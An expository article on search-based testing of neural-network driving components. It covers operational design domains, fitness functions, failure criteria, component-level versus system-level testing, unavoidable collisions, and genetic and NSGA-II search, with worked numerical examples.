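# Search-based testing of deep learning systems and their sensitivity to operating conditions

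## Learned driving components and the conditions they are built for

Search-based testing treats finding software failures as an optimisation problem. An algorithm runs a test, works out from the result how close the software came to failing, and uses that to choose the next test. Engineers use the method on the neural networks that help to drive cars, mostly in a simulator, where they can set the fog, the height of the sun, the shape of the road and the speed of a pedestrian. Manufacturers use the same conditions to state where and when a vehicle may drive itself. Testers therefore want to know whether the software fails and which conditions matter. They identify these conditions with sensitivity analysis, a set of statistical methods that divide the variation in a result among its causes.

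### What a network does in a vehicle

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a typical automated driving system into four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Perception turns the data into a description of the surroundings, including lanes, traffic lights, other vehicles and people. Planning predicts where the moving objects will go and picks a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking commands. Deep neural networks do most of the detection in perception and also help predict movement. Some designs replace perception, planning and control with one "end-to-end" network that converts sensor data into driving commands.

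A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a camera image x, it computes an output f(x; θ), where θ denotes all the parameters. A pedestrian detector returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, pavement, car or sky. A steering network returns a single number, the steering angle. Training adjusts θ in many small steps until the average error is small over a large set of example images with known correct outputs.

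Developers train a pedestrian detector without writing down what a pedestrian looks like. In conventional code, the requirement for an emergency brake might be to brake fully once the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. A programmer turns that into a condition, a reviewer can find the line, and a tester can try 1.4 and 1.6 seconds. A detector is required to find every pedestrian, but no one can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, which is largely why developers use a neural network. The training images take the place of a specification, but they are examples rather than rules. The network runs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a tester who has executed every line of code has learned almost nothing about which images the detector gets wrong. Testers therefore have to try inputs and look at the outputs.

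### Testing the component and testing the vehicle

A component-level test checks a network's output on given inputs, with no vehicle reacting to it. For example, a tester gives an object detector a set of images, compares its boxes with the correct ones and counts the misses. In a system-level test, the network's outputs control a vehicle in a simulator or on a track, and the tester observes how the vehicle behaves. Tang and colleagues, who call component-level tests "module-level", found that most earlier surveys had covered only the vehicle as a whole. Most of the studies behind those surveys ran in simulators, because tests on real roads are expensive.

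Tests on recorded images and tests in a moving vehicle can disagree, because errors build up or cancel as the vehicle moves. If a steering network steers half a degree too far left, the error looks harmless on recorded images, but it carries a moving car towards the edge of the lane. The camera's view there is unlike most of the training images, so the next errors may well be larger.

Errors also cancel out just as often. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 30 of 900 images, taken at 30 images a second from a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the misses come singly, the car covers about 0.46 m during each one, and tracking software can carry the pedestrian's last known position forward. If all 30 come in a row, the car covers almost 14 m with no pedestrian in its description of the road. The miss rate is one in thirty in both cases, so a component-level test that reports only the miss rate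 does not distinguish them.

However, a component-level test on an existing image needs only one pass through the network, which usually takes a fraction of a second, while a system-level test that simulates a drive can take minutes. Many projects therefore run far more component-level tests than system-level ones.

### The operational design domain

Engineers design a driving system, or a single feature of it, for a specific set of operating conditions called its operational design domain (ODD). The industry takes the term from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the latest edition of a document by SAE International, an association of engineers. The document's definition includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

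The same document ranks automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible. At level 3, the system drives by itself inside its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system also handles its own failures inside the ODD, and a level 5 system has no ODD limit.

Driving systems on sale today can have a very small ODD. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the level 3 systems of the German premium brands worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h. The speed limit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot recently rose to 95 km/h. BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series this year, and Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same in two of its models. S&P Global attributes the weak demand partly to the narrow domain and the price of €6,000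 to €7,000. To widen the domain, a manufacturer has to show that the system copes with the added conditions.

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the international standard for describing an ODD, sorts operating conditions into scenery (everything that stays in place, including the type, geometry and surface of the road), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). Much of this classification came from an earlier British specification, PAS 1883. Its 2020 edition, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), gives units for the conditions and includes the ODD of a real trial, which the Capri project held away from public roads at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The British Standards Institution has since rewritten the document as a guide to applying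 the ISO standard (*PAS 1883:2025*, 2025), but the 2020 edition is still a convenient place to find conditions with numerical values.

| Factor | Measure and suggested bands in Khastgir | Limit in the Capri trial |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | m/s, averaged over 2 to 10 minutes, plus gusts; near gale from 13.9 to 17.1 | up to 15 m/s |
| Rain | mm/h; light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above | up to 10 mm/h |
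| Snow | visibility; light above 1 km, moderate 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km | light and moderate |
| Fog | meteorological optical range, in metres | no entry |
| Light | day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux; elevation of the sun in degrees | day and night |
| Road type | motorway, minor road, shared space and others | shared space only |

Such a list is difficult to turn into tests. The Capri limit for rain, 10 mm/h, lies near the bottom of the "heavy" band, which runs from 7.6 to 50 mm/h, so most tests in "heavy rain" would fall outside the ODD. Rain also varies over seconds and tens of metres, so Khastgir requires a rain limit to include the measurement interval and area. The scope of the revision, as set out in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of this for wind and rain.

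A simulator's fog setting must be converted to a meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air cuts a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If the light decays as exp(−βd) over a distance d, the range is ln 20 / β, or about 3/β, so a setting of β = 0.03 per metre means a range of about 100 m. The Capri definition has no entry for fog, so a tester could run that setting and still not know whether the result counts against the system.

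Limits can also depend on one another. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle with a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. A checklist with one limit per row cannot express this, so the specification also shows an ODD as text. A note in the specification's list of attributes gives them all equal weight, and another advises developers to consider combinations, such as a high rainfall rate with a strong breeze, without indicating which ones. Only tests of the particular system can show which attributes matter most to it and which combinations to consider.

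ISO concedes that in practice an ODD definition will never cover every attribute or event of the place where the vehicle drives. The standard calls the conditions of that place the target operational domain. The vehicle needs a safe way to give up the driving task when it leaves its ODD. A test that varies only the factors listed in the ODD definition does not show how the vehicle responds to unlisted conditions.

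### Factor, scenario and test run

A factor is one condition in the ODD that a test can vary, such as the rain rate. ISO distinguishes an ODD, which describes the operating conditions, from a scenario, which describes how traffic participants behave in some part of those conditions and may also define what the vehicle should do. For example, "rain up to 10 mm/h, shared space" belongs to an ODD, while "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as the vehicle approaches" is a scenario.

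The standard defines four stages of detail for a scenario: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary words, like the sentence about the van. An abstract scenario puts that description in a formal language that a computer can process. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as a walking speed of 0.5 to 3 m/s, rain of 0 to 10 mm/h and a sun elevation of 0 to 60 degrees. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as 1.4 m/s, 6 mm/h and 12 degrees. A search algorithm takes a logical scenario and generates concrete ones from it.

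A test run is one execution of a concrete scenario, together with its result, such as a smallest distance of 0.8 m between vehicle and pedestrian. Two runs of the same concrete scenario can end differently if the simulator has random elements or if the timing of its software varies.

The operational design domain (ODD) also affects how a tester should judge a run. ISO calls for scenarios inside the domain, at its boundary and outside it. The Capri vehicle, for example, should drive safely in rain of 6 mm/h, but at 30 mm/h it should not drive itself at all, and the tester should check whether it refuses to start or hands over control in time.

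### Three questions and the data they need

People who test a driving system may want to know whether a failure exists, which factors lead to failures, or how often failures will happen in use. A set of test runs that suits one of these questions is usually wrong for the others.

A single genuine failure inside the operational design domain (ODD) is enough to show that the system can fail there, however the tester found it. A search can therefore use all its test runs on the harshest conditions it has found. Showing that the system never fails within the ODD is much harder, because even ten thousand passing runs leave some combinations of conditions untested.

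To learn which factors drive failures, a tester needs both passes and failures from across the whole range of each factor. Suppose a search algorithm drifts towards low sun early on and spends 900 of its 1,000 runs with the sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon. It finds 90 failures in those runs and 10 in the other 100. Most of the failures occur at low sun because the algorithm runs most of its tests there. The failure rate is 10% in both groups, so the results give no evidence that the sun's height matters.

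Predicting how often a system will fail in use also requires knowing how often each condition occurs on the road. Suppose a system fails in half of its encounters with pedestrians in dense fog and never fails otherwise. In a town where one encounter in 1,000 takes place in dense fog, it fails once in 2,000 encounters. On a coast where one encounter in 50 does, the same system, with the same test results, fails once in 100. The two places differ in their target operational domain, but the ODD does not record this difference because it lists the conditions the designers allow, not how often they occur. Even when those frequencies are available, turning test results into a failure probability takes further assumptions.

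### Where search-based testing came from

Search-based testing began with ordinary programs. In 1976 Webb Miller and David Spooner used numerical optimisation to generate floating-point inputs that would make a program follow a chosen path. If a bug occurs only when a 32-bit integer x equals 500, a random input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it, but an algorithm that keeps reducing the distance |x − 500| finds it quickly. In the 1990s researchers began using genetic algorithms for the same purpose, and in 2001 Mark Harman and Bryan Jones named the wider field search-based software engineering.

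In the early 2000s, Oliver Bühler and Joachim Wegener at DaimlerChrysler applied search-based testing, previously aimed at branches in code, to the behaviour of a simulated automated parking system. Their algorithm varied the parking space and the car's starting position to reduce the distance between the car and the obstacles around it. Around 2016, Raja Ben Abdessalem, Shiva Nejati, Lionel Briand and Thomas Stifter extended the method to vision. They searched for failures in a camera-based pedestrian warning system by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. Both searches needed a program that runs and a distance to measure, but not the source code, so researchers could apply the method to neural networks, whose code contains no rules for a tester to read.

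## Stating a test as a search problem

Before a search can start, a tester has to decide which conditions the algorithm may vary, how to score a test run, and which runs count as failures. These decisions limit what any search algorithm can find, and a careless failure criterion can fill the results with failures that do not matter.

### The parts of the problem

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, define a search problem by the following parts:

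- S is the system under test.
- D is the search domain, or search space: all the combinations of factor values that the algorithm may try. With n factors, a test input is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ).
- F is the set of fitness functions. Running S on the input x produces m scores, F(x) = (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)). Lower scores mean that the run came closer to a failure.
- O is the failure criterion. It converts the scores into 1 for a failure or 0 for a pass.

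The failing inputs are then all x in D for which O(F(x)) = 1. Sorokin and colleagues also include the aim of the search in the definition, because looking for the single worst failure is a different task from looking for failures of every kind.

In this definition the failure criterion depends only on the scores. If the scores record the distance to a pedestrian and the speed of the car, a run in which the car hits a wall counts as a pass.

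Nobody knows the set of failing inputs in advance. A tester can approximate it by running the system on a regular grid of inputs. Sorokin and colleagues did this for a system with three factors, trying 25 values of each. The 15,625 runs took about 43 hours. With six factors, a grid this fine would take about 77 years.

### A pedestrian in a car park

The three-factor system is an industrial automated valet parking system, which drives a car to a parking space without a human driver. It detects objects with lidar, plans a path and follows it. In the test scenario, simulated in Prescan, a pedestrian hidden behind an object crosses the car's path from the right.

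The search varies the car's top speed from 0.3 to 3 m/s, the pedestrian's speed from 0.5 to 2 m/s and the time at which the pedestrian starts walking from 0 to 5 s. The input x = (2.4, 1.2, 1.8) therefore means a car with a top speed of 2.4 m/s and a pedestrian who sets off after 1.8 s at 1.2 m/s. The algorithm sets a multiplier between 0.1 and 1, from which the parking software calculates the car's top speed, and the car can still brake.

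The simulator returns the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian over time, and the test calculates two scores from them. The first, f₁, is an "adapted distance" that combines the gap ahead of the car with the gap to its side and treats a pedestrian in front of the car as more critical. The second, f₂, is the car's speed when it is closest to the pedestrian. The test needs both scores because a car is not at fault if it creeps up to a pedestrian and stops, or if it drives faster but stays well away.

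The safety requirement is that the car keep a minimum distance from people and objects whenever its speed exceeds a threshold. A failure is therefore a run in which the car gets closer than that distance while exceeding that speed. However, the paper prints the criterion as f₁(x) < th₁ and f₂(x) < th₂, where th₁ and th₂ are thresholds. If f₂ were simply the speed, this criterion would select runs in which the car is slow.

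The thresholds in the experiments clear this up. The most lenient criterion is f₁ < −0.7 and f₂ < −1. A car driving forwards never has a negative speed, so f₂ must be the speed v with its sign reversed, and f₂ < −1 means v > 1 m/s. The reversal is needed because the algorithm minimises every score. The first score cannot be a plain distance, which is never negative, or a distance with its sign reversed, because lower values would then mean larger gaps. Sorokin and colleagues describe f₁ < −0.8 as closer than f₁ < −0.7, so f₁ must be the negative of a closeness score c that grows as the gap shrinks. The criterion is then:

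O = 1 if c > c₀ and v > v₀, and O = 0 otherwise.

Sorokin and colleagues used three versions, which they named after the size of the failing set that each one produces.

| Criterion | Closeness c above | Speed v above |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.7 | 1 m/s |
| Medium | 0.8 | 2 m/s |
| Small | 0.9 | 2 m/s |

A run with c = 0.85 and v = 1.6 m/s is a failure under the first criterion and a pass under the other two. A failure count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the thresholds used to define failure.

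### Turning conditions into numbers

A search algorithm works on a list of numbers, so every factor needs a numeric encoding. Speeds and times are already numbers, but their scales differ. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) searches for collisions between two cars on a simulated two-lane motorway, and first scales every factor to a value between 0 and 1. A factor p with limits p_min and p_max becomes x = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min), so a speed of 24.5 m/s in a range of 20 to 29 m/s becomes 0.5.

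Each input contains 11 numbers: the position, lane, heading, speed and target lane of each car, and the number of a recorded series of manoeuvres for the second car to repeat. Lanes and recordings are whole numbers, so the program rounds them after converting them back. With two lanes, a change from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect, while a change from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the car to the other lane. The recordings are even harder to search. Recording 12 may have nothing in common with recording 13, so small changes to the recording number don't help an algorithm that looks for better inputs close to good ones.

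Other encodings consist almost entirely of categories. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving scenario with 32 attributes of the road, the vehicle, the weather and the surroundings. Each attribute takes one value from a fixed list, such as "sunny", "rainy" or "snowy". Such an encoding covers very different scenes with little effort, but it cannot identify a threshold, such as 7 mm of rain an hour, at which a network starts to fail. Ul Haq and colleagues chose the attributes from a set of real driving images and from the settings their simulator offers, so the search leaves out any ODD factor that the simulator cannot set.

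Some combinations make no sense, so an encoding also needs constraints. Ul Haq and colleagues limit the vehicle to 20 km/h on steep curved roads and allow a weather severity value only in rain or snow. A constraint can also express an ODD limit that depends on another condition, such as a lower top speed in rain. An algorithm that produces a forbidden combination can discard it, replace it with a nearby permitted one or give it a bad score.

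A tester can also alter the camera image instead of the scene. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, applied 18 standard image corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, while the car was driving. In a search, the factors are the type and strength of the corruption. Such changes also work on real images, without a model of the scene, but they cannot move a pedestrian or bend a road. They can also be physically wrong. For example, a uniform grey layer over the image dims near and distant objects equally, although real fog hides distant objects more.

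Shapes are usually encoded as control points that determine a smooth curve. As Stocco and colleagues mention, Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella's test generator draws roads with Catmull-Rom splines, which are curves that pass through their control points. Moving one point sideways by a few metres tightens a bend, so the search can try curves that a category such as "curved road" would not distinguish. A single curve cannot represent a junction, and some sets of points produce a road that crosses itself. Sorokin and colleagues similarly encode handwritten digits as control points of Bézier curves. They keep each change small because a large one can make a 5 unrecognisable to people as a digit.

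The least restricted encoding uses a generative model, a neural network trained on many images to turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a new image. A search that changes this vector can vary textures, clothing and backgrounds that nobody thought to list as factors. The search rarely produces images unlike the training images, and some of its images show scenes that could not exist. The individual numbers seldom correspond to a single condition such as fog or sun angle, so a tester cannot tell from a failing vector where in the ODD the problem lies.

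### Scores that guide the search

The failure criterion alone gives every passing run a 0, so it cannot guide the choice of inputs until the search has found a failure. A fitness function must also rank the passing runs by how close they came to failing.

Sorokin and colleagues score a network that classifies handwritten digits by subtracting its highest confidence in any wrong digit from its confidence in the right one. Suppose the network correctly classifies two images of a 5. For the first, its confidence is 0.90 in "5" and 0.05 in "8", which gives a score of 0.85. For the second, the values are 0.50 and 0.40, which gives a score of 0.10. Both images pass, but the second is closer to being misclassified, so it is the better starting point for the next change. A negative score means the network is wrong. In one of their examples, it classified a 5 as an 8 with a score of −0.79.

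| Fitness function | How to compute it | Where it stops guiding the search |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | smallest gap to another road user during the run | at zero, where gentle and violent collisions score the same |
| Time to collision | gap divided by closing speed, smallest value of the run | whenever the gap is not closing, as it then has no finite value |
| Lane deviation | largest distance from the centre of the lane | above any upper limit, such as the 1.5 m in Ul Haq and colleagues' study |
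| Prediction error | average difference between the network's output and the correct one | where a few large errors disappear in the average |
| Confidence gap | confidence in the right class minus the highest confidence in a wrong one | close to 1, where the network is almost certain of many different images |

A search stalls on flat stretches, where many different inputs get the same score. Humeniuk and colleagues' function has one. It starts from a safe distance between a car and the vehicle ahead of it:

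d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) / 2a + 0.2 v_f + 5

Here v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles in m/s, a is a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², and 0.2 s is the reaction time. Each step of a run scores (d_safe − d) / d_safe if the actual distance d is below d_safe, and zero otherwise. When both cars travel at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 m. The runs that train the second car to provoke collisions start at that speed with the cars at least 32 m apart. Any gap of 10 m or more scores zero at these speeds, so a manoeuvre that closes the gap to 11 m scores the same as one that leaves it at 80 m.

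The function adds up these values over up to 40 steps and gives a bonus of 30 for a collision that the tested car should have avoided. A run in which the cars stay at half the safe distance for all 40 steps scores 20 without a collision. High fitness therefore doesn't prove a failure, and the tester still has to apply the criterion.

A smooth score can also lead the search to the same kind of failure repeatedly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, point out that most methods score scenarios by how close they come to a collision and then keep working on those that are already close. Their method first looks for scenarios with conflicts, an earlier stage in the development of a collision, and then alters them until the vehicles collide. On Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, it found up to 12 types of collision in a single run, twice as many as the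 best earlier methods, with fewer simulations.

### Prediction errors and driving failures

Component-level searches often maximise the prediction error, which a tester can compute without simulating a drive. Such a search is useful only if large prediction errors coincide with bad driving. Ul Haq and colleagues checked this with three steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a public competition held by the online school Udacity. They tested each network on 90 scenarios in Prescan at both levels.

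The component-level test counted as a failure if the mean absolute error in steering angle was 2.5° or more. For n images with correct steering angles θᵢ and predicted angles θ̂ᵢ, this error is (1/n) Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|. The system-level test counted as a failure if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

| Network | Both pass | Only component-level test fails | Only system-level test fails | Both fail |
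|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 1 | 40 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 57 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 1 | 53 | 23 |

The car strayed too far in 224 of the 270 drives, and in 150 of those the component-level test had found nothing wrong. In one drive, the error stayed below 1° in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre because the small errors added up. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which the component-level test could replace the drives. None of their rules predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy.

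Part of the gap may come from the 2.5° limit, which Ul Haq and colleagues chose to match a drift of one metre. At 30 km/h a car covers 22.5 m in 2.7 s, and if it travels at 2.5° to the lane, it moves about 1 m sideways. This calculation treats the steering error as an error in the car's direction of travel. If the front wheels stay 2.5° off instead, a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase follows a curve and drifts about 4 m over the same distance. A stricter limit would therefore be reasonable, although they report that many disagreements remain when they halve it.

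Stocco and colleagues repeated an earlier version of this study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and did not confirm the disagreement. Their first main objection was that the correct steering angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which takes a different path from the network and so encounters different images. The second was that the error was averaged over the whole drive, most of which may have gone well. A network that is 1° off for 57 seconds and 12° off for the last 3 passes with an average error of only 1.55°.

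For their own tests, they trained Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11 m track, both physically and in simulation. They caused failures by corrupting the camera images. They calculated the error only for the last three seconds before the car left the track, using the angle from the most similar training image as the correct angle.

On the same simulated failures, the component-level test missed 11 of 18 for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur when it used averages over the whole lap, but two and none when it used averages over the last three seconds. Across failing and failure-free runs, the two levels agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur in the simulator, and in 83% and 86% on the physical car.

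The replication shows that large prediction errors occur just before a failure. However, a tester can identify the last three seconds only after a system-level test has shown when the car left the track, and a set of recorded images may contain none like those from that period. The runs were also easy to tell apart, since each was either a clean lap or one with enough corruption to push the car off the track. Ul Haq and colleagues' warning still applies to a tester who has only recorded images.

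The physical car also showed the opposite mismatch, with prediction errors but no driving failure. The component-level test raised a false alarm in 4 of 18 clean runs for Autumn and 5 of 18 for Chauffeur. Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's false alarms and found that the network had simply driven differently from the person whose steering counted as correct. In one bend it steered 16° to the right and the person about 10°, and elsewhere it began a left turn a few images early. A search for the largest prediction error would favour such inputs, even though the car drives safely on them.

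One way to avoid both faults is to take the component's inputs from system-level runs. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the messages between a driving system's modules and used them to rebuild the inputs of its planning module. The resulting planning tests reproduced all 658 collisions from the system-level tests and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. This makes known failures quicker to study, but testers must first find them in a full simulation.

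### Collisions that no driver could avoid

In system-level tests, a search that rewards short distances can succeed by making another vehicle swerve into the car from half a metre away. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call the result a false rejection, because the system fails a test that no system could pass. They argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios ignore the vehicle's physical limits, such as how hard it can brake.

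In 2020, Alessandro Calò, Paolo Arcaini and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a collision was avoidable. They first search for a collision and then for other settings of the same path planner that avoid it in the same scenario. If such settings exist, the collision was avoidable. If the search finds none, the collision may still have been avoidable, because a different planner might have avoided it.

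*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a rule that takes less computation and is based on the last two seconds before impact. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any point in those two seconds, the car has at least 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m, where v is its speed in m/s and 6.5 m/s² is the assumed deceleration. At 50 km/h, that distance is about 16 m. The paper treats the result as weak evidence because the rule checks only whether a generic controller had room or time to avoid the collision.

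At high speed, the two-second limit can classify an avoidable collision as unavoidable. Suppose a car drives at a constant 100 km/h into a stationary lorry, with no room to steer around it. Two seconds before impact, the car is 56 m away and needs 61 m to stop, so the rule classifies the collision as unavoidable, even if the lorry was in plain view for 300 m.

Humeniuk and colleagues instead judge the behaviour of the other vehicle. They discard a collision if that vehicle cut in or braked when the distance was less than d_safe, or if it accelerated in the same lane behind the tested car. They write these rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time, so that a program can apply them to every run. Taken literally, the last rule also discards a crash that the tested car caused if the other vehicle had accelerated behind it much earlier, because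 the rule covers the whole run up to the collision.

The required distance also depends on the assumed driver. For a car travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, *Teach-to-Crash* requires about 50 m of clear road, while Humeniuk and colleagues' formula gives a safe distance of 72.5 m. A 60 m gap therefore satisfies only the first rule. Raising the formula's reaction time from 0.2 s to 1 s would add 20 m to its safe distance.

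Even with these uncertainties, it helps if the search distinguishes valid collisions from invalid ones. Humeniuk and colleagues compared methods on two simple driving controllers, giving each method 4,000 evaluations. A learning method that rewarded every collision found fewer valid collisions than a genetic algorithm. Learning with a reward for valid collisions found more than either, and adding a search over starting positions and speeds raised the number of valid collisions by 60% to 70%. The simulator is two-dimensional and gives the controllers exact positions and speeds, so these results apply to driving decisions and don't cover perception errors.

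The way a study measures collisions can change which search method appears better. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, beat random testing when combined with a search over several scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) repeated the comparison without a distortion caused by how the original study measured collisions, and the advantage over random testing disappeared.

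A failure criterion can also be too lenient. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed. The car passes the test whether or not its software detected the light. To avoid such a false acceptance, a test has to make the car respond in a way the tester can observe.

Li and colleagues also question the assumption that a system that passes a hard test will pass easier ones of the same kind. They report that this does not hold for most of the eight open autopilots they tested. A search that keeps moving towards harder conditions can therefore miss failures in easier ones.

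## How the search algorithms find failing inputs

Once a tester has fixed the search space, the scores and the failure criterion, a search algorithm selects which tests to run. Most keep a small set of tests, slightly change the promising ones and run the modified versions. They differ mainly in how they identify promising tests, which gets harder as the number of scores grows.

### Random testing as the baseline

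The simplest method draws each factor value at random from its range and ignores the results of earlier runs. If a fraction p of the search space fails, n random runs include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding a failure, a tester needs 299 runs if 1% of the space fails and 2,995 runs if 0.1% does. The valet parking simulation takes about ten seconds per run, so these searches would take roughly 50 minutes and a little over eight hours, respectively. A run in CARLA, an open-source simulator with detailed towns and weather, can take five minutes. At that speed, a tester can complete only 48 runs in four hours, which gives a 38% chance of finding a failure if 1% of the space fails.

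Random testing needs no fitness function, cannot get stuck in one region of the search space, and lets a tester run all the simulations in parallel. Unlike the results of a guided search, the share of random runs that fail is a direct estimate of p, the probability of failure. Random testing is hard to improve on when failures are common. If 10% of the space fails, 29 runs give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

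A search algorithm is worth using only if it finds more failures than random testing, or finds them sooner, on the same budget. Both methods depend on chance, so researchers run each one several times. Many then report the Vargha-Delaney effect size, the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and researchers usually call anything above 0.71 large.

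### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random tests and gradually replaces them with better ones. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) lists three operations that produce each new generation: selection, crossover and mutation. In a simplified example, the population consists of four valet parking tests, and the only score is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. The distances here are invented, and real populations usually have dozens of tests.

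| Test | Car's top speed | Pedestrian's speed | Pedestrian starts after | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.8 s | 1.1 m |
| 2 | 0.9 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 4.2 s | 5.6 m |
| 3 | 2.8 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 3.0 s | 2.0 m |
| 4 | 1.5 m/s | 1.9 m/s | 0.4 s | 3.7 m |

One generation then goes as follows:

1. Selection: the algorithm draws two tests at random and keeps the one with the smaller distance as a parent. It draws tests 1 and 4 and keeps 1, then draws 2 and 3 and keeps 3.
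2. Crossover: the parents swap some of their values. Test 5 takes the car's speed from test 1 and the rest from test 3, which gives (2.4, 1.6, 3.0). Test 6 gets the other values, (2.8, 1.2, 1.8).
3. Mutation: the algorithm makes a small random change. It moves the start time in test 6 from 1.8 to 1.6 s.
4. Simulation: the tester's simulator runs both new tests. The smallest distance is 2.3 m in test 5 and 0.6 m in test 6.
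5. Replacement: the algorithm keeps the best four of the six tests, which are 6, 1, 3 and 5, and drops 2 and 4.

The average distance in the population has fallen from 3.1 m to 1.5 m after two new simulations. The algorithm repeats these steps until it runs out of time or reaches a set number of generations.

Crossover doesn't always help. Test 5 combines values from the two best tests but is worse than either. A near miss requires the car and the pedestrian to reach the same place at the same time, and the swap separated values that worked together. Selection removes such tests, but only after each has been simulated. A population of 50 over 20 generations takes 1,000 runs, which is under three hours at ten seconds per run and about 83 hours at five minutes.

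Other algorithms change one or two of these steps. A (μ + λ) evolution strategy makes λ new tests from μ old ones and keeps the best μ from both groups. A (μ, λ) strategy keeps the best μ of only the new tests, so it can lose a good test after one generation but is less likely to get stuck on the same few tests.

Particle swarm optimisation has no crossover. It treats each test as a point x that moves through the search space with a velocity v:

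v ← w v + c₁r₁(own best − x) + c₂r₂(swarm's best − x), then x ← x + v

Here w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a test has a start time of 2.0 s and a velocity of 0.2. The best start time it has found so far is 1.8 s, and the swarm's best is 1.2 s. With w = 0.73, c₁r₁ = 1 and c₂r₂ = 0.5, the new velocity is 0.146 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.454, and the start time moves to about 1.55 s.

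Moghadam and colleagues compared these algorithms on the built-in driving agent of the BeamNG simulator. The tests were road shapes, and a run failed if more than a set share of the car left its lane. With the looser driving limits, the (μ + λ) strategy triggered considerably more failures within the time budget than the other tools, including five from a 2021 competition. All the new versions improved on the group's earlier tool, which used NSGA-II, a more elaborate algorithm. However, the group had also added a better starting population and new crossover and mutation rules, so the algorithm may explain only part of the improvement.

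### Ranking tests with two scores

The example above used only distance, but a parking test also needs the car's speed. A tester could combine the two into one score, but would then have to decide how many centimetres of distance are worth one metre per second. NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II), which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, avoids this decision by comparing tests on each score separately.

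One test dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on every score and more dangerous on at least one. For example, four parking tests could be compared on distance and speed, where a smaller distance or a higher speed is more dangerous.

| Test | Distance | Speed | Tests that dominate it | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 m | 1.0 m/s | none | first |
| B | 0.9 m | 2.5 m/s | none | first |
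| C | 1.2 m | 1.5 m/s | B | second |
| D | 0.6 m | 0.8 m/s | A | second |

A dominates D because the car comes closer and drives faster in A. B dominates C for the same reasons. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since the car comes closer in A but drives faster in B. The first front contains every test that no other test dominates, here A and B. The algorithm then sets these aside and repeats the comparison on the rest. C and D form the second front because the car comes closer in D but drives faster in C, so neither dominates the other.

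In each generation, NSGA-II creates as many new tests as the population holds, runs them and sorts the old and new tests together into fronts. It then fills the next population one front at a time, starting with the first. When a front has more tests than there are places left, the algorithm selects those that have few others near them.

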